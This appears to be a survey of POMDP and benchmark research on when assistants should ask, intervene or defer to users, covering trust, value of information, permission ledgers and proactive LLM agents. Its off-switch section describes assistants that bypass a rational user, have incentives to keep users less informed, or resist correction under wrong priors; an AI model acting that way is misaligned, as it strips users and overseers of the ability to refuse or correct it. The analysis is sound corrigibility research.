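Estimating initiative is difficult because once the assistant prompts the user, it can't observe when they would have started on their own. If it prompts at 9:10, it learns only that the user had not started by then. Chu and colleagues handle this with a method from reliability testing, where engineers often stop a test before every part has failed. In simulations with three kinds of user, the resulting prompts did at least as well as prompts at the best fixed time.

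To decide whether to ask, the assistant measures the entropy of its belief as a fraction of the maximum. If this fraction is below a threshold, it treats the most likely activity as the true one. Otherwise, it looks up what it would do for each of the most likely activities. If it would prompt the user for at least one of them, it asks what they are doing, and if it would wait in every case, it waits.

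This approximates the value of information. It avoids pointless questions when nothing is due, but the assistant still asks a question even when every likely activity calls for the same prompt. For example, if medicine is due and the user is either eating breakfast or doing nothing, the assistant may ask which, although it would give the same reminder either way.

Chu and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated user who was having breakfast, taking medicine or doing neither. The sensors detected only objects used for both breakfast and medicine, such as a cup.

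| Rule | Questions per run | Wrong prompts | Missed prompts | Average delay in starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only if a prompt may be due | 1.2 | 0% | 2% | 2.9 steps |
| Never ask | 0 | 15% | 27% | 6.4 steps |
| Always ask when unsure | 4 | 1% | 2% | 2.7 steps |

The selective rule prompted about as accurately as always asking, with 70% fewer questions. However, it treats every answer as certain and does not estimate whether the user is free to answer. If users often ignored its questions, its results would probably be closer to those of never asking.

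### Trust

In the models so far, a user may fail to respond. A user who distrusts the assistant may also stop it from acting. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies this with a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks its human supervisor to steer the arm. If it tries alone, the supervisor can interrupt and take over.

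The state contains the supervisor's trust, which is hidden and either high or low. It also contains two visible variables, the difficulty of the current object and whether the last experience with the robot was good or bad. The reward is 3 for a successful attempt, -4 for a failed one, 1 for asking and 0 for an interrupted attempt.

To fit the model, the researchers had 39 students supervise a robot that sometimes asked for help at random. They dropped six students for inattention or not following instructions, which left 33 with 71 trials each. They then used a standard algorithm for models with hidden states to estimate how trust changes, based on when the students interrupted:

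| What the robot did | Chance that high trust falls | Chance that low trust recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with an easy object | 0 | 0 |
| Failed with an easy object | 0.71 | 0 |
| Succeeded with a hard object | 0 | 0.64 |
| Failed with a hard object | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Asked for help with a hard object | 0 | 0.13 |

When the robot tried to collect a hard object, supervisors let it continue with probability 0.94 if their trust was high and 0.43 if it was low. Under the model's best policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless it is more than about 73% sure that trust is high.

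Considering only a single trial gives the same threshold. The robot succeeds with 75% of hard objects, so an uninterrupted attempt earns 1.25 on average, while asking earns 1. Trying is therefore better if the chance of being left alone is above 0.8, which requires a belief in high trust of (0.8 − 0.43)/(0.94 − 0.43), or 0.73. The robot benefits from tracking trust, but planning how to rebuild it seems to have made almost no difference to the threshold.

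Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a hard object can repair trust, because it makes the robot look cautious. Their evidence is weak. The estimated chance of trust recovering is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true chance could be zero.

The researchers then compared the trust-aware policy with one that ignored trust and never asked. Twenty new people worked with both, and the researchers analyzed data from 18 of them. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other, a statistically significant difference. Participants also rated their trust higher after working with the trust-aware robot (50.7 versus 44.9).

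A gap of 15 points is larger than the model can explain. By the paper's estimates, the policy that never asks should score about 76 over the 40 trials. If the robot succeeded as often as in the first experiment, no policy could average more than about 81, even if nobody interrupted. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the robot succeeding more often by chance.

### Recent tests of workload and expertise

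Some supervisors give better help than others. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) models a robot that explores tunnels and can alert an operator when it gets stuck. The hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful at that moment. The robot uses a neural network's summary of the recent past instead of calculating an explicit belief. The network learns from logs of 134 simulated runs to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help.

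In simulations and a study with a physical robot, this policy made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts. It helped novices without making experts do worse. But if nobody answers an alert and the robot stays stuck, the reward function gives the robot a reward of 1, because the alert was justified. The robot could therefore learn to keep alerting an operator who is too busy to answer, which is the opposite of the free-or-busy model's policy.

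An assistant also has to judge how much a user can take in at once. *Balancing the Mental Load* (van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, 2026) treats the player's working memory as the hidden state in a game about defusing a bomb. An agent chooses how many wires to give the player to remember, from three to ten, and sees only whether the player recalls them correctly. The agent is penalized more for giving more wires than the player can remember than for giving too few.

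The study split 120 participants into three groups of 40. One group used a simple rule that added a wire after each success and removed one after two failures in a row. Another used a POMDP based on published research about memory, fatigue and stress, and the third used a version fitted to data from players. Both POMDP groups made significantly fewer errors than the simple-rule group, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly.

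The POMDP agents did worse than the simple rule at first. According to the study's regression, players with the research-based version were right about 41% of the time on the first trial, compared with 75% for players with the simple rule. By the twelfth trial, the figures were 83% and 34%. The simple rule started with three wires, which almost anyone can remember, whereas the POMDP agent started by treating all eight capacities as equally likely and had to learn from the player's mistakes. Fitting the model to player data did not significantly improve results further.

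## What happens when the model of the user is wrong?

A POMDP policy is optimal only for the probabilities and rewards in its model, and for a single user most of these numbers are guesses. Nobody has measured how often this user answers messages on a busy day, or how much a question disrupts their work. A telephone company can estimate such numbers from thousands of callers, but a personal assistant has data from only one user, who may write one big report a month.

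In the Friday report example, a finished report is worth 10, reallocating it is worth 6 now or 5 later, and a question subtracts 0.5. If the assistant assumes that the user answers 80% of questions when the true rate is 30%, it will ask whenever its belief that the user is stalled is between 0.125 and 0.625. At the true rate, asking is best only between 0.33 and 0.41. The assistant therefore asks when it should wait if its belief is between 0.125 and 0.33, and asks when it should reallocate if its belief is between 0.41 and 0.625.

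| Belief in stalled | Value the assistant expects from asking | Value it gets | Best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | Wait (8.0) | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 6.1 | Ask (6.1) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.25 | Reallocate (6.0) | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 5.1 | Reallocate (6.0) | 0.9 |

At a belief of 0.6, an answer leads to an average value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and silence leads to a late handover worth 5. With the true answer rate of 0.3, asking is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 5 − 0.5 = 5.1. The assistant asks because its model predicts that asking is worth 0.1 more than reallocating, but asking is actually worth 0.9 less.

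Small errors can do only limited harm. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, use a known bound on how much the value of a fixed policy can change when the rewards and transitions are slightly different:

$$\|V - \hat V\| \le \frac{\|R-\hat R\|}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\|\hat R\|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\|T_{s,a}-\hat T_{s,a}\|_1$$

The hats mark the second model. With $\gamma = 0.95$, rewards no larger than 10, an error of 0.1 in the rewards and a total error of 0.02 in the transition probabilities, the bound is 2 + 76 = 78. No policy can get a total discounted reward above 200, so the bound is too loose to be reassuring. It does suggest that errors in modeling how the user's state changes can matter much more than errors in the rewards, because they affect every later step.

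### Learning the numbers in use

An assistant can correct its model of the user as it works. Png, Pineau and Chaib-draa (2012) write in *Building Adaptive Dialogue Systems Via Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* that research on dialogue systems had usually assumed the POMDP's parameters were known. An earlier exception is the dialogue manager for a robotic wheelchair in Doshi and Roy's *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* (2007). Its hidden state is the user's intended destination, which is one of five places. The dialogue manager can ask where to go, confirm a destination, drive there or do nothing.

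Like Fern and colleagues' assistant, the manager starts from imaginary observations and adds real ones. It does this after every successful dialogue. Because it can't observe the user's intention directly, it first infers the most likely sequence of hidden states from the whole conversation. Then it improves its existing policy with a few more solver steps. In simulation, solving the problem as fully as possible after each dialogue took 136 seconds on average, while doing more steps when the model had just become more certain took 19 seconds and earned about the same reward.

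The rewards show how far off a designer's guesses can be:

| Event | Guess in simulation | True value in simulation | Guess for user test | User's own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking where to go | −1 | −10 | +1 | −30 |
| Confirming the right place | −1 | −1 | +10 | −1 |
| Confirming a wrong place | −10 | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| Driving to a wrong place | −50 | −500 | −200 | −500 |

Doshi and Roy chose the errors in the simulation themselves, so the user test is more informative. They had expected the user to find a question slightly welcome, but the user rated it at −30.

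In simulation, the learning manager outperformed one that kept its initial guesses. In a user test of 36 dialogues, the average reward was 37.2 with learning and −16.9 without. Most of the difference came from the parking lot, which the user called "the deck", a word the designers had not linked to any destination. For the information desk, the learning manager did worse (−35.8 against 39.0), which Doshi and Roy attribute to a single outlier. In another test, with real speech recognition, learning raised the average reward from 45.0 to 55.9. Doshi and Roy call these tests anecdotal, and the wheelchair did not drive anywhere during them.

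Some simulated users changed their minds halfway through a dialogue. The manager's model gave this a low probability, so the manager usually attributed everything the user had said to the final destination. As a result, it overestimated the noise in its observations and became slightly too cautious.

Doshi and Roy also can't guarantee that the manager will ever find the best policy, because its current policy determines what data it gets. The report example shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant's estimate of 80% counts as five imaginary questions, four of them answered. At a belief of 0.6, asking is best only if the answer rate is above 75%. One unanswered question lowers the estimate to 4/6, or 67%, so an assistant that was wrong to ask at that belief quickly stops asking.

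If the assistant starts with one answer in five, however, it estimates a 20% chance that the user will answer. Asking is never the best action when that estimate is below 25%, so the assistant never asks and the estimate never changes. Even if this user would answer every question, the assistant keeps losing 1.5 on each report for which its belief is 0.4.

### Asking what to do

The user can also correct the model by telling the assistant which action was right. In *A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters for Robot Interaction Management*, Atrash and Pineau use this feedback to learn how a wheelchair user's words relate to six movement commands. They argue that a person finds it easier to name the right action than to describe the hidden state.

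The program keeps 20 candidate POMDPs. At each step it asks an oracle for the right action and shifts its estimates towards the candidates that would have chosen that action. It gives rare observations more weight, because otherwise it might learn only to repeat the most common action, which in a dialogue is often another question. Every 1,000 steps it replaces the three least likely candidates. The program learned to match the oracle more often, while a standard classifier using the last two or four exchanges had difficulty doing so.

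But the oracle was a handmade POMDP, not a person, and the program consulted it at every step. An assistant that asked its user what to do at every step would save them no work. The program's starting estimates were also proportional to the true values, and it was given the rewards and transitions. Atrash and Pineau point out that different observation functions can produce the same policy, so agreement with the oracle doesn't show that the learned observation function is right.

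A more selective method is to ask only when a mistake would be serious. Doshi and Roy (2008), in *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, argue that a dialogue manager that learns from rewards has to make mistakes to find out how bad they are, and that users get tired of scoring every action. Their manager can also ask "meta-queries", such as "Should I go to the printer?" The hidden state includes the model's parameters, so an answer can update the manager's beliefs about both the current request and the user in general.

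Including the user model in the hidden state also gives the assistant a reason to test a low estimate. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to answer 40% of questions or none, so a question has a 20% chance of being answered. At a belief of 0.4, asking then lowers the expected value of the current report by 0.1. But an answer would show that the user does reply, and asking would then raise the expected value of every later report of this kind by 0.3. The first question is worth asking if at least two more such reports will follow.

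#### Asking only when the risk is high

Solving this larger POMDP is intractable in general. Doshi-Velez and colleagues sample a set of models instead and calculate how much each action is expected to lose compared with the best action in each model $m$:

$$\text{risk}(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,\big[\max_{a'} Q_m(b_m,a') - Q_m(b_m,a)\big]$$

If even the safest action has a risk greater than the cost of a query, the agent asks an expert what to do. Otherwise, it takes the safest action.

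In the Friday report example, suppose the assistant's belief is 0.6 and it cannot ask about progress. It considers two models equally likely. In one, reallocating is worth 6 as before, and in the other it is worth nothing because the user would resent it so much. Waiting is worth 5 in the first model, because the assistant can still reallocate later, and 4 in the second. The risk is therefore 2 for reallocating and 0.5 for waiting. The assistant asks "Should I give this report to a colleague?" if the penalty for asking is 0.3, but waits if the penalty is 1.

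Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested the method on six small problems with between 2 and 26 states. The agent started with almost no knowledge of the model, kept 50 samples and learned over 5,000 interactions. It earned fairly steady rewards from the start because the expert's answers made up for what it didn't know, and it generally asked less often over time. Its final reward was higher than that of an agent that never asked, by 60 on the tiger problem and 125 on a grid navigation problem. On another problem, the agent that never asked had nearly caught up by the end.

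The agent provably makes only a finite number of queries, since it asks only when its models disagree and each answer rules out at least one of them. The proof depends on the user answering, because an ignored query rules out nothing. In these tests, the expert was a solver that knew the true model and always replied. The method also assumes that all doubt about the model will disappear after the next step, so the agent never takes an ordinary action just to learn about the user and would not ask the exploratory question in the example above.

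All these methods choose among models that the designer has allowed. Suppose stalled users reply less often, but every candidate model assumes that all users reply at the same rate. More data will then only improve the estimate of the average reply rate, and the assistant still won't be able to treat a particular user's silence as evidence that the user is stalled.

### Penalties, bans and caps

Until the assistant has learned better numbers, it needs limits on the damage it can do. In the deadline model, a designer could forbid an action with a large penalty or a reward of minus infinity. Tang and colleagues propose a cap on the probability of a severe loss. The assistant may take action $a$ only if

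$$\Pr_{s \sim b}\big[L_R(s,a) > H\big] \le \epsilon$$

where $L_R$ is the size of the loss, $H$ is the largest loss that is still acceptable, and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it.

Suppose that taking away a report that is at least half done counts as a severe loss. The assistant gives this state a probability of $q$, and reallocating would otherwise gain $G$ over the next best action:

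| Limit | The assistant may reallocate if |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | $q$ is below $G/1{,}000$ |
| Reward of minus infinity | $q$ is exactly zero |
| Cap with $\epsilon$ = 1% | $q$ is at most 1% |
| Permission record | the user has verifiably agreed |

The penalty allows more risk when the gain is larger, from 0.1% if $G$ is 1 to 5% if $G$ is 50. The cap allows 1% in both cases, so it is looser than the penalty for small gains and stricter for large ones. A cap of zero bans the same immediate actions as a reward of minus infinity but keeps infinite numbers out of the reward function. The designer still needs a solver that lets the available actions vary with the belief, because standard solvers assume that they are the same at every belief.

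The cap applies to each action separately. An assistant that takes 100 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of severe loss, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Tang and colleagues add budgets for total interruptions, questions and lost privacy. These budgets don't limit severe losses, and they hold only on average, so an assistant with a budget of three interruptions a week could interrupt six times one week and not at all the next.

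Large penalties also make it harder to learn the model. In the analysis by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the number of sampled models needed to estimate risk grows with the square of the range of rewards. If a penalty of 1,000 widens the range from 10 to 1,010, the formula asks for about 10,000 times as many models. (The formula is pessimistic. It suggested over 3,000 samples in their tests, where 50 worked well.)

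A more basic problem is that penalties, bans and caps all depend on the assistant's belief, which is calculated from the same guessed numbers as the rest of the model. If the assistant puts the chance that a report is half-done at 0.5% when it is really 20%, the 1% cap lets it go ahead. Even a penalty of minus infinity has no effect if the model wrongly gives the forbidden state zero probability, for example because it assumes that nobody can finish half a report in a day.

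### A record of permission

Tang and colleagues make permission independent of the assistant's beliefs by keeping it in a separate ledger, which lists what the assistant may do, to what, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event can change the ledger, such as the user giving consent, changing its scope or withdrawing it. Before each decision, the assistant removes every action that the ledger doesn't allow, then applies the cap on severe loss to the rest. Staying silent is always permitted. If the ledger has no entry for a handover, the assistant can still ask, but it can't make the handover, however sure it is that the user would approve.

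Suppose the user accepted 19 of the last 20 handovers. The assistant might reasonably estimate a 95% chance that they would agree to the next one, but the user hasn't answered yet. They may have a new reason to refuse, such as confidential salary figures in this report. If the assistant acts on its estimate, the user loses the chance to refuse.

The evidence for the forecast is also biased. The assistant sees reactions only to the handovers it chose to make, and it can't distinguish a user who noticed one too late to object from a user who approved. Tang and colleagues warn that a high acceptance rate can come from choosing easy users or from persuasive defaults. If behavior counted as permission, any such error in the model would give the assistant more authority. A forecast is still useful for deciding whether asking for permission is worth the interruption.

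The rule is expensive when users rarely answer. Take the Friday report at a belief of 0.8 and an answer rate of 30%. With permission, the assistant would reallocate at once for a value of 6. Without it, waiting is worth 2, because the report has to stay with the user. Asking about progress and permission together is worth

$$-0.5 + 0.3\,(0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5) + 0.7 \times 2 = 2.7$$

if every stalled user who replies agrees to the handover. The missing permission therefore costs 3.3. The user can avoid most of this by agreeing in advance, for instance that the assistant may reassign this report if there has been no edit by Wednesday. The ledger can record that condition, but it can't tell whether the handover is a good idea, so the assistant still needs its model.

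### When deferring scores lower

An assistant with the right goals might defer to its user without a rule requiring it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason to expect this. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human stops the robot whenever the action would do harm. The robot therefore defers because waiting has the highest expected value, for the same reason that an answer obtained without effort or delay never lowers the expected value of a decision.

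*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows, and lets each side have private information. The human and the assistant still share the same payoff, the human is perfectly rational, and waiting carries no penalty.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

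| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from running the code and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, it gains the 3 that a user with version 1.0 would have turned down, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal policy, so an assistant that shares the user's goals exactly will still sometimes bypass a perfectly rational user.

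If the assistant could say which kind of code it had, the user could make the right choice in every case, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without losing anything. The same is true if it observes nothing relevant that the user doesn't already know.

Giving the user somewhat more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the best policy is always to wait if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the best policy is to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less. If the user doesn't consider why the assistant is asking, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the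 assistant can have an incentive to keep them less informed.

#### If the payoffs are wrong

An assistant that defers only when deferring scores higher will stop deferring if a change in its information or the payoffs makes another option score higher. The original result is also sensitive to errors in the model of the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that an agent with a wrong prior about a person's values or rationality can still resist correction.

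In the file example, suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong files and is really worth −12, but the assistant still thinks it is worth −1. Its policy of running legacy code at once now earns an average of (3 − 12 + 5)/4 = −1. An assistant that never runs code without approval can discard legacy code itself and ask only about modern code. If the user knows this, the average payoff is 5/4 = 1.25, whether the true value is −1 or −12. Requiring approval therefore lowers the average payoff by 0.5 if the assistant's payoffs are correct and raises it by 2.25 if they are wrong, so the rule is worth having if the chance of this error is above about 18%. An assistant that knew this chance could work out the same answer, but a designer who had thought of the error would probably have corrected the payoff table.

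Garber and colleagues acknowledge that if the payoff function leaves out some of what the user wants, an agent that avoids shutdown to maximize it could be worrying. Their game has a single round, and they don't know how often examples like theirs occur in practice. Their assumption that asking is free also makes deferring look better than it would in an office.

Another approach ranks deference above the payoff instead of deriving it from the payoff. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi adapts the one-round version of this game and proves that a small set of separate utilities is enough to keep the assistant open to correction. The ranking is lexicographic, so a lower-ranked utility can never outweigh a higher one. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out, this approach doesn't require the assistant to be uncertain about what the user wants. No expected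 gain can override the ranking, just as none can override the permission ledger.

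## How do assistants built on language models decide when to step in?

The assistants in the earlier sections needed a designer to list the hidden states in advance. An assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, can read a user's emails, calendar and messages and guess at needs that nobody listed. But its guess about the user is usually implicit in how it processes the text rather than stored as an explicit belief, so nobody can look up the probability it gives to the state "stalled".

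Researchers still use POMDPs for these assistants, in three ways. Some use a POMDP only to describe the problem. For example, in their survey of proactive assistants, Tang and colleagues call their POMDP an "analytical language" and don't assume that existing systems solve it. Others use a POMDP to define the setting in which they train or test an assistant. A few specify the model and compute a policy from it, at least approximately.

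### Aura

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) specifies a POMDP and solves it approximately. The system changes how a chatbot explains something while the answer is still appearing on the screen. The hidden state is whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and the evidence comes from a webcam pointed at the user's face. Aura can carry on as before or switch to an analogy, an example, a summary, simpler words or a sympathetic tone.

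Aura keeps its belief outside the language model, as four probabilities that it updates with Bayes' rule. It chooses actions with the QMDP method, which gives no value to gathering information, and Aura has no action for asking "Does that make sense?" The reward function favours user engagement and includes a small penalty for each intervention.

Schuchert and Holz had too little long-term data from real users to estimate the transition probabilities, so they used GPT-4o to generate 24,929 synthetic sessions. The transition function therefore describes one language model's predictions of how people react.

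Twenty people used Aura, GPT-4o and Llama 3 (the model Aura runs on) to learn about pairs of easily confused concepts. They spent an average of 73 seconds talking to Aura, 93 to GPT-4o and 100 to Llama 3, and scored about 90% on the quizzes with all three. Eleven of the 20 ranked Aura first. But the study didn't test a version of Aura that switched styles by a simple rule, such as giving an example whenever the user looked confused, so it can't show how much the POMDP contributed.

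### Calculating what a question is worth

Four states are enough for facial expressions, but nobody can list everything a user might want. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model write the list. Their method, REVOIR, keeps its belief as a small set of possible intents in plain language, each with a weight for how well it fits the conversation. To value a question, it

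1. samples an intent and simulates how a user with that intent would answer,
2. updates the weights in light of the answer,
3. proposes several actions and scores the best one under the new weights.

REVOIR averages the results, subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question, and asks only if the remaining value is higher than the value of acting immediately. It looks only one question ahead, so it solves the POMDP approximately.

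On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR did around 6% better than a version that always asked.

The method can also compare asking before acting with being corrected afterwards. In an invented example, the assistant is 60% sure what the user means, the right action is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0. Asking a question reveals what the user means but subtracts 1. If the action is final, acting is worth 6 and asking is worth 9. If the user can correct a mistake, and doing so subtracts 2, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The assistant should then act first, because the user has to explain only when the guess is wrong. In a question-answering test, REVOIR likewise found that asking often had no advantage over acting and being corrected.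 Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions as they did more reasoning.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar one-step calculation without calling the problem a POMDP. The language model gives a probability for each possible intent, simulates the answers to a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, and gives new probabilities after each simulated answer. The method subtracts a fixed penalty per question and stops asking when no question's expected benefit exceeds that penalty.

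The method was compared with a rule that keeps asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. In the tests, naming the right animal was worth 1 and naming the right disease was worth 10. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure in both cases and one question would settle the matter. Asking then raises the expected value by 0.3 for the animal and 3 for the disease, so if each question carries a penalty of 0.5, the assistant should ask only about the disease. A single confidence threshold ignores the difference in stakes and treats the two cases alike. Across 20 combinations of task and question penalty, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18.

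After each imagined answer, the model states new probabilities instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule, so they may be inconsistent. Suppose it gives its best guess a probability of 0.6, but reports 0.7 after every imagined answer to an irrelevant question. If the task is worth 10, the question then appears to be worth 1 when it is worth nothing. REVOIR could make a similar error because it also uses a language model to set its weights.

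Both methods also assume that the user will answer, so they don't ask less often when replies are rare, unlike the assistant in the Friday report example.

Other researchers train the language model itself to ask better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) explains that models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless rewarded for reducing uncertainty. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also trains models with a measure of information gain. As with planners that reduce entropy, the assistant may learn to ask about things that don't affect what it should do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that theories of this kind all predict that a question's value depends on its timing, but that earlier work had not measured this.

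### PARE-Bench

In those tests, the user has already asked for something. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that have to notice a need themselves. Its benchmark, PARE-Bench, has 143 tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email, calendar, messaging and shopping. In a typical task, a user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate texts that they are out of soap. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

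Another language model, GPT-5-mini, plays the user. It has to open apps and move between screens as a person would, while the assistant can read and use every app directly. In each turn, the user acts first. The assistant then looks up whatever it needs and either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant carries out the task with full access to the apps. If the user declines, it goes back to observing. The assistant can't change anything without the user's agreement, much as with a permission ledger.

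Nathani and colleagues define this setting as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the user's goals, but they use the POMDP only to describe the test. Each assistant is a language model with written instructions, and its only record of the user is the text of what it has seen so far. None of the assistants solves the POMDP or calculates the advantage of intervening over staying silent.

They ran seven models four times on each task:

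| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Premature proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% | 18.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% | 26.5% |
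| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 74.7% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded equally often, but Gemini made proposals in 50% more turns. A low proposal rate alone is weak evidence of quality, since Gemma also made few proposals and most of them were useless. The user accepted 64% of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen's main difficulty was that it often failed to carry them out.

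A proposal is premature if the user sets it aside to find out more. When an email arrives, the assistant sees all of it but the user sees only a short notification. If the assistant immediately offers to schedule the meeting that the email mentions, the user has to open the email before deciding. Waiting one turn would often have been better, even though the assistant already had all the information it needed, because the user could have caught up. In the models from earlier sections, an assistant instead waits to learn more itself.

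The ten-turn limit may make these proposals look worse than they are, because between 62% and 80% of them were still unresolved when the run ended.

Nathani and colleagues suggest training assistants on the POMDP's rewards. These include 1 for an accepted proposal, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for anything else, with a separate reward if the user's goals are met at the end. The proposal reward alone would encourage premature proposals. The user accepted 16.0% of Gemma's proposals immediately and rejected 6.4%, so Gemma's reward would average about 0.1 per proposal, and it could increase its total by making more, even though three-quarters of its proposals were premature. A penalty for proposals that the user sets aside would help prevent this.

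### Newer models and work done in advance

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, tested nine models in a simulation called Proactivity-Gym. The nine include Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6, which are newer than the versions in the PARE-Bench tests. Each of the simulation's ten scenarios lasts seven to ten simulated days. The user's trust is hidden, like the state in a POMDP, and the assistant has to infer it from their earlier interactions, though Oh and colleagues don't formulate the simulation as a POMDP. The assistant's picture of the user is again in its text and memory files.

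The simulation separates doing the work from presenting it, so an assistant can prepare something overnight, when the user doesn't need the computer, and show it the next morning. In the earlier models, the assistant did nothing but watch while it waited, but this one can work while it waits to interrupt.

Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work. It was weaker at timing: it put urgent work first and deferred competing work in 51.7% of cases, and in 52.4% it went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing, suggesting or doing the work. Every other model scored below 20% on timing. More reasoning raised GPT 5.6 Sol's score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9, but its scores for trust levelled off. The tasks and measures differ from PARE-Bench's, so comparing the results doesn't show how much assistants improved between the two.

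Oh and colleagues also showed written scenarios to 30 people. Participants accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with their current work, but accepted help prepared during an inactive period 97.8% of the time, even when they would have to correct it the next morning. The participants were judging imagined situations, but the difference is large.

### Telling when someone needs help

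In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) test the timing of help separately from the ability to complete tasks. They describe the problem as maximizing the value of help over time, minus a penalty for intrusion, but train a language model called IntentFlow to make the decision instead of solving a POMDP. For each new piece of conversation, IntentFlow can stay silent, give quick help such as explaining a term, or search its long-term memory before deciding whether to help. Its information about the user comes from the recent conversation and a stored profile, and it doesn't assign probabilities to the user's possible needs.

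Their test has 3,936 turns from transcripts of real speech, and 41.9% of the turns call for help. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct when help was needed | Correct when it was not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
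| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before the training | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |

Several models reliably stayed silent but missed most of the turns where someone needed help. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B to produce IntentFlow nearly tripled its accuracy on those turns, with little loss on the others. IntentFlow was trained on about 100,000 examples of this task, while the other companies' models were given only written instructions. Gemini 3 Flash's average fell from 85.6% at the start of conversations to 70.8% by about the sixtieth turn, while IntentFlow's stayed above 80%.

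How common needs are affects a user's experience more than it affects these averages. IntentFlow intervenes in 14.8% of the turns where it should stay silent. On the test's mix of turns, about 80% of its interventions are useful. If only 2% of the turns in an ordinary day called for help, about 10% of its interventions would be useful.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 500 hours of screen recordings from volunteers, most of them students. It treats timing as a yes-or-no prediction, with no POMDP and no explicit belief. The assistant has to predict from the last five minutes of activity whether the user is about to turn to an AI tool. About half of the test cases are similar moments when the user didn't.

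The best model given only written instructions, DeepSeek V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time, and about 39% of its interventions were unwarranted. GPT-4o-mini intervened nearly every time. It caught 96% of the moments when the user wanted help but was right only 54.9% of the time overall. In the PASK test, however, most models intervened too rarely, so how readily a model appears to intervene depends heavily on the test and the instructions.

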